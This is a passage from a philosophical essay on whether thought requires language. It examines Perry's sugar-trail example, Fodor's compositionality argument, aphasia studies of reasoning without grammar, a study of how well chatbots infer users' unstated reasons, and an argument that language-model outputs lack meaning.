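Dummett's axiom is too strong as a claim about the order of inquiry. Wynn learned something about what infants expect by timing how long they looked, and we can learn what an ant has worked out by watching where it runs. Asking is still by far the best way to make fine distinctions between thoughts, such as a thought about the oldest tree in sight and one about the tree the cat climbed last time, but it works only with creatures that can answer.

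The main argument for the claim that there is no thought without language has failed. As Roskies says, this does not prove that Malcolm's dog believes anything, but its behaviour suggests that it does, and the reasons for denying this are now weaker than that evidence. A restricted version of the claim may still be true of conscious reflection on one's own thoughts, or of thoughts that can come to mind in any setting. Bermúdez's critics have shown that his arguments for it fall short, but not that it is false.

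The explanatory reading does not strictly imply that a wordless creature has no thoughts, but if the dog has thoughts, anyone who explains *all* thought through the use of sentences cannot explain them. Dummett avoids this problem by separating proto-thoughts from thoughts. Sentences explain the thought of the man who remembers his document, and something else explains the canoeist's proto-thoughts. This view is consistent, and Butterfill's complaint that understanding a sentence is no easier to explain than grasping a thought does not refute it. But every child starts without words and later learns to speak, and Dummett would need to explain how she does this without already having some of the thoughts that her first sentences express.

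## A shopper who spills sugar: what sentences leave out

On the exhaustion version of Parallelism, a person's sentence leaves out nothing in the content of the thought. We can test this only with someone who can speak, since dogs and infants have no sentences for their thoughts. In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, Perry (1979) recalls noticing a trail of sugar on a supermarket floor. He pushed his cart up one side of a tall counter and down the other, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him about the mess. The trail got thicker with every lap, but he never caught up with anyone. Then he realised that the torn sack was in his own cart, and he stopped to straighten it.

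Perry would have expressed his new belief as "I am making a mess". The word "I" is an *indexical*, a word, like "now" or "here", whose reference depends on who says it, or when, or where. Perry asked what could replace "I" and still explain why he stopped.

Perry had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess. This belief was true and about him, since he was that shopper, but he kept walking. "John Perry is making a mess" seems to explain better why he stopped, but it does so only if he also believed that he was John Perry, and that belief contains the indexical again. We overlook this because people usually know their own names. Perry points out that "De Gaulle is making a mess" would explain his behaviour just as well if he also believed that he was de Gaulle.

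A more detailed description doesn't help. Suppose Perry thought of himself as the only bearded philosopher in a Safeway store west of the Mississippi. He would still need to believe that he was that philosopher. He might also have forgotten that he had shaved and gone to the A & P instead. Then it would be false that the bearded philosopher in the Safeway was making a mess, but still true that Perry was, so the two beliefs can't be the same.

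A belief that is about him directly, rather than through a description, isn't enough either. Perry imagines mirrors at the ends of the counter. He sees a shopper in one of them, doesn't recognise himself, points and says "He is making a mess". This is true and about Perry, but it would only make him push the cart faster.

The same thing happens with times and places. A professor who wants to be punctual knows all morning that the department meeting starts at noon, but gets up only when he thinks "It starts *now*". Two lost campers with the same guidebook can agree that every sentence in it is true but disagree about which lake is in front of them.

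Perry could express his thought by saying "I am making a mess", but nobody can find a sentence that would express it no matter who said it. Some philosophers infer that there are thoughts only one person can have, and Perry notes that Frege seems to have accepted something like this for "I". This view is awkward for Frege because he had introduced thoughts as things that many people can share.

Perry had no decisive argument against private thoughts, but he preferred to distinguish *what* someone believes from the *state* in which he believes it. Everyone who is ready to say "I am making a mess" is in the same kind of state, and we can expect all of them to look into their carts. But each believes something different, because each belief is about a different person. Perry and a bystander who points at him can also believe the same thing in different states. To keep a belief as time passes,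 people often have to change states, for example from "The meeting will begin" to "The meeting is beginning". Rip Van Winkle, who slept for twenty years, woke up in his old states and so came to believe falsely that he was a young man.

If Perry is right, what a person believes is systematically related to the sentence that explains their actions, but the two don't match. He allows a perfect match only for beliefs without any indexical element. Someone who finds a slip of paper that reads "I am making a mess" can tell what state the writer was in, but has to know who wrote it to tell which person the writer believed to be making a mess.

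Some philosophers deny that indexicals are essential. Ruth Millikan, in *The Myth of the Essential Indexical* (1990), argues that acting does not generally require considering how an indexical relates to what it refers to. "I" refers to whoever is speaking, and a shopper can straighten a sack without considering who is speaking. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue in *The Inessential Indexical* (2013) that the puzzle is just another form of Frege's puzzle about the Morning Star. In *Are There Essential Indexicals?* (2022), Perry explains what he originally meant. The critics mostly dispute whether "I" has a unique role in explaining action. They can grant that "I am making a mess" and "The shopper with the torn sack is making a mess" express different thoughts, which is enough to show that a third-person description leaves something out.

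### "He decided to write it there later"

The finder of Perry's slip of paper needs only one more fact. Most sentences are much more *inexplicit* than that, meaning that their words fail to settle the content that the speaker has in mind. Someone who hears "He decided to write it there later" has to work out:

- who he is;
- what he decided to write, and whether that means composing a speech, filling in a cheque or copying down a phone number;
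- whether "there" is a town, a hotel room, the back of an envelope or a chapter of a book;
- what "later" is later than, and roughly how much later;
- whether "later" goes with the writing or with the deciding.

Perhaps Tom was at the post office with a postcard and no pen, and decided to write it at the hotel after dinner. Or perhaps an engineer decided to put a warning in the appendix of a report once the test results were in. The same seven words could express either thought. A listener who knows English perfectly but knows nothing about the situation can't tell which of these the speaker has in mind, or whether it is a third.

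The words "he", "it" and "there" show the hearer where something is missing, but sentences often leave things out without any such sign. Fodor's example was "It's three o'clock", said to someone who has asked the time in the middle of the afternoon. The speaker means that it is three in the afternoon, here, but the sentence has no word for the afternoon or the place.

### Fodor's argument

Fodor thought that this settled whether language or thought comes first in the order of explanation. Krempel (2019), in *Can Compositionality Solve the Thought-or-Language Problem?*, reconstructs and criticises his argument, which he published in 2001. It relies on *compositionality*, the property a system of symbols has if the content of a complex symbol comes from the contents of its parts and the way they fit together. Krempel's illustration is the sentence "Twenty blue monkeys dance tango in Japan".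 Hardly anyone has met it before, but any English speaker can understand it by combining the words. Fodor's argument goes roughly like this:

1. Either sentences get their content from thoughts, or thoughts get theirs from sentences.
2. Whichever has content in its own right must be compositional, since nothing else would explain how people can think and say endlessly many new things.
3. A compositional sentence must be explicit, with a part for every part of its content.
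4. The content of a sentence is the thought that it expresses.
5. Sentences often lack a part for some part of that thought, as "It's three o'clock" lacks one for the afternoon.
6. So language is not compositional.
7. A thought can't be inexplicit about its own content, because a thought simply *is* its content.
8. So thought is compositional, and sentences get their content from thoughts.

Krempel's most serious objection is that the argument is circular. In step 4, Fodor compares a sentence with the thought in the speaker's mind and concludes that the sentence falls short. Someone who agrees with Dummett that sentences get their meaning from their use has no reason to accept that standard. In step 7, Fodor assumes that a thought doesn't get its content from anything else, such as a sentence. He therefore relies on thought coming first to show that thought, rather than language, is compositional,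 so he can't use its compositionality to show that it comes first. Step 8 also doesn't follow from step 7, because each thought might be an unstructured whole that matches its content perfectly and isn't composed of anything.

The conclusion also causes trouble for Fodor's argument for mentalese, which relied on an analogy with language. People who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John", because the two sentences combine the same words in different orders. Similarly, people who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, so thoughts presumably have parts too. If English isn't compositional, the analogy loses its basis. In 2008 Fodor suggested that language only appears to be systematic because it expresses systematic thoughts. But as Krempel observes, it would be strange if the connection between those two English sentences had nothing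 to do with the words they share.

Fodor saw that one could avoid step 6 by saying that the sentence and the thought differ in content. He called this "preposterous", but it is not so easy to dismiss. A nurse on the night shift and a teacher in the afternoon can both say "It's three o'clock", and the sentence surely means something common to both occasions. That common meaning could come from the words in the ordinary compositional way, while each speaker's thought contains more. The exhaustion version would then be false. Fodor kept the sentence's content equal to the thought's, but he had to admit that the words don't determine it. On either view, a reader who has only the words is missing part of the thought.

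### More shades than words

Tom could have mentioned the hotel he left out, but people may not be able to put everything they see into words, even if they try. Evans's shades of colour are the standard example. English has eleven basic colour words, and paint manufacturers have added a few thousand names, but estimates of how many shades a person with normal sight can distinguish run into the millions. "The lawn is green" is true of many lawns that look different from the one the speaker sees.

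The extra detail in what we see can easily become part of a thought. If a woman looks at the lawn and decides that her curtains should be exactly that colour, the shade is part of what she has decided. This counts against a reply that a defender of Parallelism could draw from Evans's distinction between perception and thought, that the extra detail belongs to seeing and not to thinking.

McDowell replied in *Mind and World* (1994) that she has the words she needs, namely "that shade". While she is looking at the lawn, the phrase picks out the exact colour, however few colour words she knows. He added that for this to be a concept, she must be able to go on thinking about the shade after she looks away, at least for a short time. But the philosopher Diana Raffman pointed out that people can see a difference between two very similar shades side by side, yet can't reliably tell which of the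 two they saw a little earlier. If having a concept of a shade requires recognising it again, we see more shades than we have concepts for. McDowell could relax the condition, but then it is less clear why "that shade" expresses a concept rather than just directing attention to the lawn.

Even if McDowell is right, the phrase conveys the colour only to people who can see the lawn. If the woman writes "The curtains should be that shade" on a postcard, her sister can't tell which colour she means. So his reply saves the expressibility version only if a sentence may rely on whatever the speaker is looking at.

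### Saying it in full

In *Speech Acts* (1969), Searle proposed the Principle of Expressibility, that whatever can be meant can be said. He knew that people often say less than they mean, but thought this could always be avoided in principle. He did not claim that the right sentence would have every effect the speaker wants, such as the effect of a poem, or that anyone else would understand it.

In the dissertation *Thought, Language, and Reasoning* (2021), Fraissler tests the principle on hard cases, including metaphor and the philosopher Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary. Mary is a scientist who has learned every physical fact about colour from inside a black-and-white room, and then she sees something red for the first time. If she learns something new, it is hard to think of a sentence from which she could have learned it beforehand. Fraissler concludes that there is nevertheless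 good reason to believe Searle's principle. But the principle supports only the expressibility version. If it is true, the speaker could have told us what Tom wrote and where, but a hearer who has only "He decided to write it there later" still doesn't know.

A longer sentence can save the exhaustion version only if it contains everything the speaker had in mind and nothing else. "On 3 March Tom Reilly decided to write the postcard to his mother at the Hotel Bristol after dinner" is much better, but there are many Tom Reillys, and Vienna and Warsaw both have a Hotel Bristol. We can add a birth date and a street address, and will soon have said enough for practical purposes. However, Tom may not know the date or the name of his hotel, in which case the sentence includes things that were never in his thought. It also leaves Perry's problem unsolved, because to pick up the pen that evening Tom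 has to think something like "I can write it now", and adding names and dates to the sentence doesn't supply that thought.

Other philosophers try to show that sentences contain more than we hear. "It's raining" normally means that it is raining at some particular place, though no word refers to the place. Jason Stanley, an American philosopher of language, argued that the grammar of the sentence contains a *hidden variable*, a silent element that works like a pronoun and stands for the place. His evidence comes from sentences like "Every time Tom lights a cigarette, it rains", which we naturally take to mean that it rains wherever Tom is at the time. The place varies with the occasion, just as the mother varies with the boy in "Every boy phoned his mother", where the pronoun "his" produces the variation.

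If there are enough hidden variables, each part of the thought has a corresponding part in the sentence, though some parts of the sentence are silent. This would save the structure version and answer step 5 of Fodor's argument. Cappelen and Ernie Lepore, who had written with Fodor on compositionality, objected that the test finds variables everywhere. "Wherever Tom goes, two plus two is four" makes sense too, but few people would conclude that arithmetic has a silent slot for a place. Penco's complaint about Dummett's "most fundamental form" also applies here. If we add a silent element whenever a thought turns out to contain more than its sentence, nothing could ever count against the match, so we need independent grammatical evidence for each silent element. And a hidden variable shows only that the hearer must supply a place, not which place the speaker has in mind.

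### Is the silent sentence the thought?

One could go further and claim that we think in these partly silent sentences. Philosophers have usually rejected this claim, arguing that English is learned, public, ambiguous and different from Quechua, while the language of thought would have to be innate, private, unambiguous and much the same in everyone. Dupre (2020), in *What would it mean for natural language to be the language of thought?*, replies that these contrasts depend on an everyday idea of language. Linguists who follow Noam Chomsky study a mechanism inside each speaker's mind, which they take to be largely innate and the same across the species. On their view, much of the difference between English and Quechua, perhaps including word order, comes from turning the mechanism's products into speech.

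Dupre gives some evidence for identifying this inner language with the language of thought. We can say "Anton broke the bed" and "The bed broke". We can also say "Anton made the bed", but not "The bed made". The last sentence is ungrammatical, and it is also hard to say what complete thought it would express if it were allowed. Wolfram Hinzen, who has defended the identification in most detail, takes cases like this as a sign that the limits of grammar are also limits of thought.

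But Dupre also raises a new problem. "The child seems sleeping" is ungrammatical, but everyone knows what it means. If the inner grammar doesn't produce this sentence but we can still think the thought, then some of our thoughts are not sentences of the inner language. The obvious reply is that a hearer corrects it to "The child seems to be sleeping", which the grammar does produce. Dupre thinks a defender can explain away many of these examples, but some are harder. The number of possible counterexamples has also grown, because as linguists' grammars have become more abstract, they have had to classify more of what people say and understand as ungrammatical.

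If the identification of thoughts with sentences succeeds, the structure version holds in its strongest form, because a thought would be a sentence and so would have a sentence's structure. This would help readers less, because the sentence that matched the thought would be in the writer's head, and they would still have to reconstruct it from the words on the page.

### What people were thinking when they typed

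*ThoughtTrace* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected real messages to chatbots, along with notes on what the writers were thinking, whereas philosophers usually invent the sentences they discuss. The researchers recruited 1,058 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each person chose two everyday tasks, such as planning a trip or a gym routine, and spent up to ten minutes on each with a chatbot's help. Participants could type their reason for sending each message and their reaction to each reply. The chatbot, which ran on one of 20 language models, never received these notes. The researchers collected 10,174 notes in total.

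They then gave the conversations, without the notes, to three leading models of the time and asked each for a one-sentence guess at the person's reason or reaction. When guessing a reaction, the model also received the person's next message, if there was one. A different model compared each guess with the note and scored it from 1 to 5. A score of 1 meant no meaningful overlap or a contradiction, 3 meant the guess captured something but missed the core, and 5 meant the two had the same meaning.

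| Model | Reasons | Reactions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.83 | 2.36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.02 | 2.87 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.94 | 2.40 |
| Average | 2.93 | 2.54 |

So the typical guess missed the main point. In one conversation, a participant asked for a quick meal to prepare before the gym, got a detailed suggestion involving microwaveable rice, and replied, "I don't currently have a microwave. Any other suggestions?" GPT-5.4 guessed that the person liked the idea but was partly dissatisfied. The participant's note expressed only enthusiasm about how detailed and organised the answer was. Most people would probably have guessed the same as GPT-5.4. Jin and colleagues tested only models on this task, so we can't tell from the scores whether people would do better.

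Some of the low scores are open to question. Another participant had asked how to start a motorcycle and what the switches do, and then wrote "Is it a must for a riders licence". In the note, the participant gave legal reasons, such as not getting arrested, and safety. GPT-5.4 guessed that the person wanted to know whether a licence required learning the switches. The guess scored 1, which Jin and colleagues attribute to the model connecting "it" with the wrong thing. But the note doesn't specify what "it" referred to. The guess restates the question and the note gives reasons for asking it, so both could be correct. People usually have several reasons for sending a message, and a guess scores well only if it matches the one they wrote down.

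This also limits what the study can show about Parallelism. The exhaustion version concerns the thought that a sentence expresses, and a question about microwaves does not express delight at the previous answer. The model's failure to detect the delight is therefore no evidence against exhaustion. The study does show how little a message may reveal about what else is on the writer's mind. In a separate test, a model scored how much of each note the participant's message had conveyed, on a similar scale. Notes on the reason behind the message averaged 3.22, and notes on the reaction to the previous reply averaged 2.00.

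The notes seem to record something real, because they helped to predict what people did. The three models' average score for predicting a participant's next message rose from 21.6 to 30.6 out of 100 when they had the notes as well as the conversation. One participant who asked about Paris received a five-day itinerary and noted that it was "almost overwhelming". With only the conversation, the models predicted further questions about the trip or cooperative answers about dates and interests. With the note, they predicted a request for a short list, and the participant did ask for the top three things to do.

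Still, these are thoughts as people reported them. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that participants who know they will have to explain themselves may form tidier opinions, and that nobody can report what they aren't conscious of. The method also can't test the expressibility version. Participants recorded their thoughts by typing sentences, so the 10,174 thoughts don't include any that they couldn't put into words.

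## People with aphasia who still reason

Unlike the participants in Jin and colleagues' study, who could type out their thoughts, a man whom researchers call S.A. could not write a sentence. An infection under his skull had damaged a large part of the left side of his brain. Afterwards he could not tell "The man killed the lion" from "The lion killed the man", but he could still subtract 59 from 13.

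S.A. has aphasia, a loss or impairment of language through brain damage, most often from a stroke. People with severe aphasia struggle to find, combine and understand words in writing as well as in speech, so the problem is not in the muscles used to speak. If they can still reason, at least some reasoning doesn't need the abilities they have lost.

### Lions and subtractions

In *Agrammatic but numerate* (2005), Varley, Klessinger and colleagues tested S.A. and two other men, S.O. and P.R. All three were in their late fifties and had lived with aphasia for at least three years. S.O. had been a university professor with advanced training in mathematics.

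The researchers tested grammar by giving each man a sentence such as "The man killed the lion" and two pictures, one with the roles reversed. Knowing the words didn't help the men choose, because both pictures contained a man, a lion and a killing. Half the sentences were passive, so the men could not succeed by assuming the first noun was the killer.

The arithmetical counterparts were pairs of problems that the men solved with the same numerals in a different order, such as 59 − 13 and 13 − 59, or 60 ÷ 12 and 12 ÷ 60. Problems with brackets corresponded to sentences with one clause inside another. Someone who reads "The man who killed the lion was angry" from left to right may conclude that the lion was angry. Similarly, someone who works out 36 ÷ (3 × 2) from left to right gets 24 instead of 6.

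| Test | S.A. | S.O. | P.R. |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken reversible sentences (of 100; guessing gives 50) | 49 | 32 | 38 |
| Written reversible sentences (of 100; guessing gives 50) | 42 | 43 | 49 |
| Reversible subtractions (of 40) | 40 | 35 | 37 |
| Reversible divisions (of 40) | 37 | 34 | 38 |
| Problems with brackets (of 64) | 45 | 52 | 43 |

The bracket scores are the least impressive, and the paper gives no scores from healthy people to compare them with. But the three men knew what brackets were for, since only seven of their combined 52 wrong answers came from ignoring the brackets and working from left to right.

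In another test, the men had to write a number between two whole numbers, then a bigger one that was still below the upper limit, and so on. S.O. wrote 2.9, 2.99, 2.995, 2.997 and 2.999, and then went on to 2.9999. S.A. got all 30 answers right, S.O. 29 and P.R. 19. None of these men could build ever longer sentences, which also requires applying a rule repeatedly to its own results.

The three people with aphasia were probably not reciting sums to themselves. S.A. matched spoken numbers between 20 and 100 to the right numerals less than half the time, and S.O. wrote the correct word for a small quantity on only 14 per cent of attempts. Neither made any mistakes when they could use numerals. All three could also multiply by 13, 15 and 18, although they had never memorized those times tables.

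However, the men had not lost all language. Each could still match about nine out of ten words to pictures, so the study shows that arithmetic can survive the loss of grammar, but not that it can survive the loss of words. Varley and colleagues also left two explanations open. The brain may have separate mechanisms for the structure of sentences and the structure of sums, or a single mechanism may handle both, and the damage may have cut language off from it while leaving numerals connected. Philosophers such as Hinzen, who identify thoughts with sentences of a hidden inner grammar, would naturally prefer the second explanation.

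### The language areas during a sum

Brain imaging can show whether the areas that handle grammar are active when a healthy person calculates. Functional MRI tracks changes in blood oxygen that accompany brain cell activity. Researchers first find a person's language areas, which lie mostly in the left frontal and temporal lobes, by comparing the response to sentences with the response to lists of made-up words. They then observe the same areas during other tasks.

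Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024) review about twenty years of this work in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*. The language areas are active when people produce or understand speech, writing and sign language, and they respond to both word meanings and sentence structure, so they do more than turn finished sentences into speech. Yet they are largely inactive when people do arithmetic, solve logic problems, read computer code or work out what someone else believes. This counts against the single mechanism. Someone could still argue that an inner grammar exists elsewhere in the brain, but they would have to explain why the areas that respond to sentence structure in every medium aren't part of it.

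Logic is the hardest case, since people normally meet arguments in sentences. Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning reveals that the language of thought is not natural language*, gave healthy volunteers in a scanner easy and harder arguments. For example, both kinds could start from the premise that a certain block isn't yellow if it is large. The easy argument added that the block is large and concluded that it isn't yellow. The harder one added that the block is yellow and concluded that it isn't large. Both involve much the same reading, but the second takes more thought. The language areas responded little or no more to the harder arguments. They also responded little or no more when volunteers had to discover the rule that turned one list of numbers into another, such as [5, 7] into [7, 5, 7], than when they applied a rule they already knew.

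Comparing hard arguments with easy ones removes anything the language areas do equally for both. If people needed the English sentences to keep the premises in mind, they would need them for both kinds of argument, and the comparison would not detect it. So the experiment shows that the *extra* deduction in hard arguments doesn't use the language areas, which is a slightly weaker claim than saying that deduction doesn't use them.

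Kean and colleagues therefore also tested two people with severe aphasia, using puzzles without sentences. One, S.A., was 78 and is very probably the man from the 2005 study, since his initials, illness and age all fit. The other, G.S., was 50. According to the McGovern Institute's *Separating logic and language*, both worked out hidden rules for lists of numbers as well as a comparison group did, and they explained the rules with gestures or sketches. When choosing the missing piece of a geometric pattern, S.A. scored 25 out of 30 and G.S. scored 26.

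Fedorenko and colleagues note that the reverse also occurs. Some people with brain damage speak normally but reason badly, and people with Williams syndrome, a genetic condition, often have intellectual disabilities while their basic grammar and vocabulary are intact. If language can survive without much reasoning, a fluent sentence is weaker evidence of reasoning than we usually assume. Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues apply this point to machines in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*.

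Fedorenko and colleagues conclude that language is mainly for communication, and they cite features of languages themselves as evidence. For example, frequent words tend to be short, and word orders tend to keep related words close together, which makes sentences easier to produce and understand. The linguist Noam Chomsky had used ambiguity as evidence for the opposite view, arguing that a system designed for communication should avoid it. Fedorenko and colleagues reply that ambiguity lets speakers reuse short words and leave out what the hearer already knows. They add that thoughts don't seem to be ambiguous. This is close to what Fodor said about "It's three o'clock", and it suggests that sentences leave so much out because hearers can usually fill in the rest and spelling it out would take effort.

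Watumull disagrees in *Language Is a "Quite Useless" Tool*, arguing that language creates thoughts instead of expressing them, and that it is primarily for communicating with oneself. But it is hard to say which sentence created S.A.'s thought that 13 − 59 is less than zero. It could have been a sentence of the hidden grammar, but then we would need some evidence that S.A. was using that grammar.

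### Patients who reason badly

Many people with aphasia do much worse than S.A. did. *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia* (Baldo, Paulraj and colleagues, 2015) compared 60 people who had had a stroke on the left side of the brain, 37 with aphasia and 23 without. In one test, they had to arrange pictures to tell a story, such as the stages of cooking a meal. People with aphasia scored 35 per cent on average and the others 61 per cent. The two groups scored nearly the same on a test of matching faces, which takes little reasoning.

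In a third test, participants had to spot what was missing from a drawing, such as a number from a keypad. Baldo and colleagues considered this much less demanding as reasoning. The averages were 49 and 69 per cent, and the gap was not statistically significant after adjustments for age, education, time since the stroke and the amount of damage. However, by the test's norms, seven of the people with aphasia were seriously impaired at finding the missing part and only five at ordering the pictures, so it is not clear that they had particular trouble with reasoning.

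The two groups also differed in more than language. The average volume of damaged brain was about 136 cubic centimetres in the people with aphasia and 32 in the others. Adjusting statistically for volume can't fully correct for this difference, especially since the effect of damage depends on where it is. Areas that matter for reasoning lie next to the language areas, so a large stroke is likely to affect both.

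Something similar may explain why calculation often fails together with language. *Numerical Cognition in Neurodegenerative Disorders*, a recent review, describes a study by Macoir and colleagues of 14 people with a degenerative disease that affects language early. They were much worse than healthy people at every kind of mental arithmetic. Their overall difficulty with numbers remained after the researchers controlled for their scores on language tests, so language loss probably doesn't account for all of it.

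If even one person with almost no grammar, such as S.A., can solve a kind of problem, then using grammar isn't necessary for solving it. Group averages like Baldo's can't overturn that, but they may show that language normally helps. Baldo and colleagues suggest that it does, by letting people talk themselves through a problem and hold its parts in memory. In *Is Relational Reasoning Dependent on Language?*, a study of 107 stroke patients, Baldo, Bunge and colleagues (2010) found that people with aphasia had particular trouble with puzzles that required working out how shapes were related, and less trouble when they only had to complete a visual pattern. S.A. and G.S. managed puzzles of this general type, so language can't be indispensable for solving them, though it may still help.

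### Talking to oneself

A more direct way to test whether inner speech helps is to block it in healthy people. In 2005, Baldo's team used a card-sorting test in which participants had to work out from feedback whether to sort by colour, shape or number, and notice when the rule changed. Healthy people did worse if they had to keep repeating a sound aloud at the same time, perhaps because they couldn't mutter "colour, colour" to themselves. But repeating a sound is also distracting. To show that speech matters, an experimenter needs to compare the repetition with an equally distracting task without words, such as tapping a rhythm.

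People also differ widely in how much they talk to themselves. The psychologist Russell Hurlburt gave volunteers a device that beeped at unpredictable times during the day and asked them to note what was in their minds. All the volunteers without schizophrenia reported some inner speech, but one reported it at 7 per cent of the beeps and another at 80 per cent. The samples were small, and people who believe that thinking is inner speech may report it when it wasn't there. In 2024, Johanne Nedergaard and Gary Lupyan compared adults who reported very little inner speech with adults who reported a lot. Those who reported little were worse at remembering words and judging rhymes, but no worse at switching between tasks. If inner speech were the medium of thought, we would expect people with hardly any of it to have much more difficulty than this.

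Carruthers takes a position between these extremes. He agrees that animals and people think a great deal without language, but he argues that the language system may also take part in thinking, even though it handles input and output. The visual system handles input too, yet if someone asks you what shape the top of a capital A encloses, you probably picture the letter and see a triangle. Thinking might use the language system in the same way.

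He proposed that the mind has separate systems for different subjects, such as the layout of a space, the behaviour of objects or other people's minds, and that sentences combine their outputs. One system might represent that the toy is in a corner with a long wall on the left, and another that a wall is blue. A sentence like "It's to the left of the blue wall" can combine the two. He meant this as a claim about how humans happen to work, and allowed that some other creature might do the same without grammar.

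The best evidence came from an experiment that Elizabeth Spelke and two colleagues published in 1999. They hid an object in a corner of a small rectangular room with one coloured wall, then turned the participants around until they lost their bearings. Earlier work had found that rats and young children in such a room often search the correct corner and the one diagonally opposite about equally, since the two have the same shape. Adults use the coloured wall to tell the two corners apart. When adults had to repeat a stream of speech as they heard it, they behaved more like the children, but repeating a rhythm didn't have this effect.

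In 2008, however, Kristin Ratliff and Nora Newcombe found that adults who were repeating speech could use the coloured wall if they were given clear instructions beforehand or if the room was larger. They also found that a second, spatial task interfered at least as much as a verbal one. Fedorenko and colleagues include combining information from different domains among the proposed roles of language that the evidence doesn't support. Carruthers's general point about borrowing still stands, but his specific claim about what sentences do in thinking now looks doubtful.

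### Language before the damage

All the people in the aphasia studies had learned to speak as children and had used language for decades before losing it. The studies are therefore evidence about whether adults use language when they think, but not about whether people need language to acquire the thoughts in the first place. Varley and colleagues made the same point, and allowed that number words may be important when children learn about numbers.

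There is some evidence that language helps people acquire ideas of exact number and matters less afterwards. S.O., a man with aphasia, could still handle exact numbers, although he could hardly write number words any more and often failed to say the right one. In 2011 Elizabet Spaepen and colleagues described deaf adults in Nicaragua who had never learned a conventional language, spoken or signed, and communicated with gestures of their own. These adults had jobs and used money, but when the researchers showed them more than three objects and asked them to lay out the same number, they often got it slightly wrong.

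Baldo and colleagues describe a woman they call Chelsea, who was born with a hearing loss that nobody treated until she was 32. She then got hearing aids and encountered language for the first time, but learned only a limited amount of it. She did well on many tests of visual and spatial skill, but badly on pattern puzzles that required reasoning and on putting pictures in order.

Lupyan et al. (2026), in *How Important Is Language for Human-Like Intelligence?*, use evidence of this sort in a reply to Fedorenko and colleagues. They accept that the adult brain has areas specialised for language, but argue that this separation may result from practice in processing grammar. If so, it tells us little about what language did for the rest of the mind while people were learning it. They add that separate systems can still affect each other. For example, hearing an object's name can help people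 see a picture they would otherwise miss, even though seeing is not a linguistic process. They also note that people with aphasia usually remain good at understanding what others think, whereas deaf children who grow up without a conventional sign language have difficulty with this. Language may help children acquire that understanding, since people often learn what others think by being told.

Fedorenko and colleagues emphasise that children like these can learn mathematics, build causal explanations and acquire a rich knowledge of the world, though some abilities come late. Delays are to be expected anyway, because a child without language misses most of what other people could teach. This is a good reply to sweeping claims based on Chelsea's case, but it works less well for the Nicaraguan adults, who dealt with numbers every day.

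Fedorenko and colleagues also cite evidence that in four-year-olds, the language areas are already distinct from those for reasoning. But most four-year-olds have been talking for at least two years, and the researchers acknowledge that little is known about how these areas change before age three. Lupyan et al. have the stronger argument here, because adult brain scans can't settle what language contributed in childhood.

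### What this does to the Priority Thesis

The findings bear most directly on the claim that there is no thought without language. If this means that all thinking uses the thinker's ability to handle sentences of a natural language, it is false even of human adults. Dummett can't call what remains in these cases proto-thought, as he did with the canoeist, because S.O. isn't tracking anything around him when he writes 2.995 after 2.99.

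These cases count less against Davidson's version of the claim, which requires a thinker to belong to a community of speakers. The men had belonged to one for most of their lives, and they could still understand many words and communicate by gesture. The aphasia studies are all consistent with a weaker claim, that a creature must once have had language to have certain kinds of thoughts, and the research on number gives that claim some support.

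Someone who agrees with Dummett could also object that the men hadn't lost every language that matters. Written arithmetic is a public notation that children learn from teachers. It has rules for combining signs, and an equation such as "13 − 59 = −46" is true or false, as a sentence is. Frege modelled his concept-script on the notation of arithmetic. Dummett holds that understanding is an ability to use signs correctly, and by that standard S.A. understands these formulas very well. The objection is fair for sums, but it doesn't cover the geometric puzzles, where S.A. had only shapes to look at.

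The explanatory reading of the Priority Thesis is harder to test with a brain scanner. Dummett wanted to say what it is to have a thought with a certain content, and Frege had already distinguished that content from what happens in anyone's head. Similarly, we explain what it is to castle in chess by giving the rules, but we don't expect a player to recite them while castling, and a player who could no longer read them might still castle perfectly well. A philosopher could likewise explain the thought that 13 − 59 is less than zero in terms of how sentences are used, without claiming that S.A. uses a sentence when he has that thought.

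This defence is legitimate, but it makes one of Dummett's arguments harder to use. He had said that we have no account of grasping a thought except as understanding a sentence that expresses it. S.A. seems to grasp thoughts whose English sentences he can't understand, judging by what he does with numerals, patterns and gestures. A Dummettian can still hold that sentences come first in explaining what S.A. thinks, but must also explain what makes it true that he is thinking it when he has lost the use of those sentences.

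## A bat in the window: whether a chatbot's sentence expresses a thought

Sita believes she has seen a flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else in the room can see that it is a cricket bat, and they take her to be saying so. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) invented a case like this in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, and they expect most people to judge that Sita has said something false. Her sentence would be true if it meant what her hearers think it means, so her intention, rather than the words or the audience, seems to settle which thought the sentence expresses.

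They argue that a chatbot has no such intentions. If it writes "A bat is stuck in the window", nothing settles which kind of bat the sentence is about, so the sentence has no literal meaning and is neither true nor false.

Words with only one meaning can raise the same problem. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", either woman could be wearing the glasses, and the glasses could belong to either of them. A boy of 130 centimetres is tall for a five-year-old but short for a human being. Hattiangadi and Schoubye go further, claiming that every word needs an intention behind it. Marks on a screen mean nothing by themselves, and people could have used them to mean anything. A "boot" is footwear in Toronto but may be the luggage compartment of a car in London. A speaker has to follow one set of conventions, and on their view only her beliefs and intentions can determine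 which set it is.

Nobody silently decides to use "bat" for the animal before speaking, so Hattiangadi and Schoubye require only *implicit* intentions. Sita has a concept for each kind of bat. If her concept of the animal leads her to say "bat", she intends the animal, even if she doesn't reflect on it. Requiring only implicit intentions makes their theory more plausible, but it also means we can't tell whether a model has them without considering what happens inside it when it writes "bat".

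### One spelling, two sets of numbers

Hattiangadi and Schoubye give several reasons to think that nothing suitable happens. A model's tokens are frequent strings of characters and often aren't meaningful units. Engineers can train the same kind of network on proteins or brain scans, and nothing in it marks its numbers as standing for words. Training rewards the network only for predicting tokens. The word "bat" also gets the same list of numbers whether the text is about caves or cricket.

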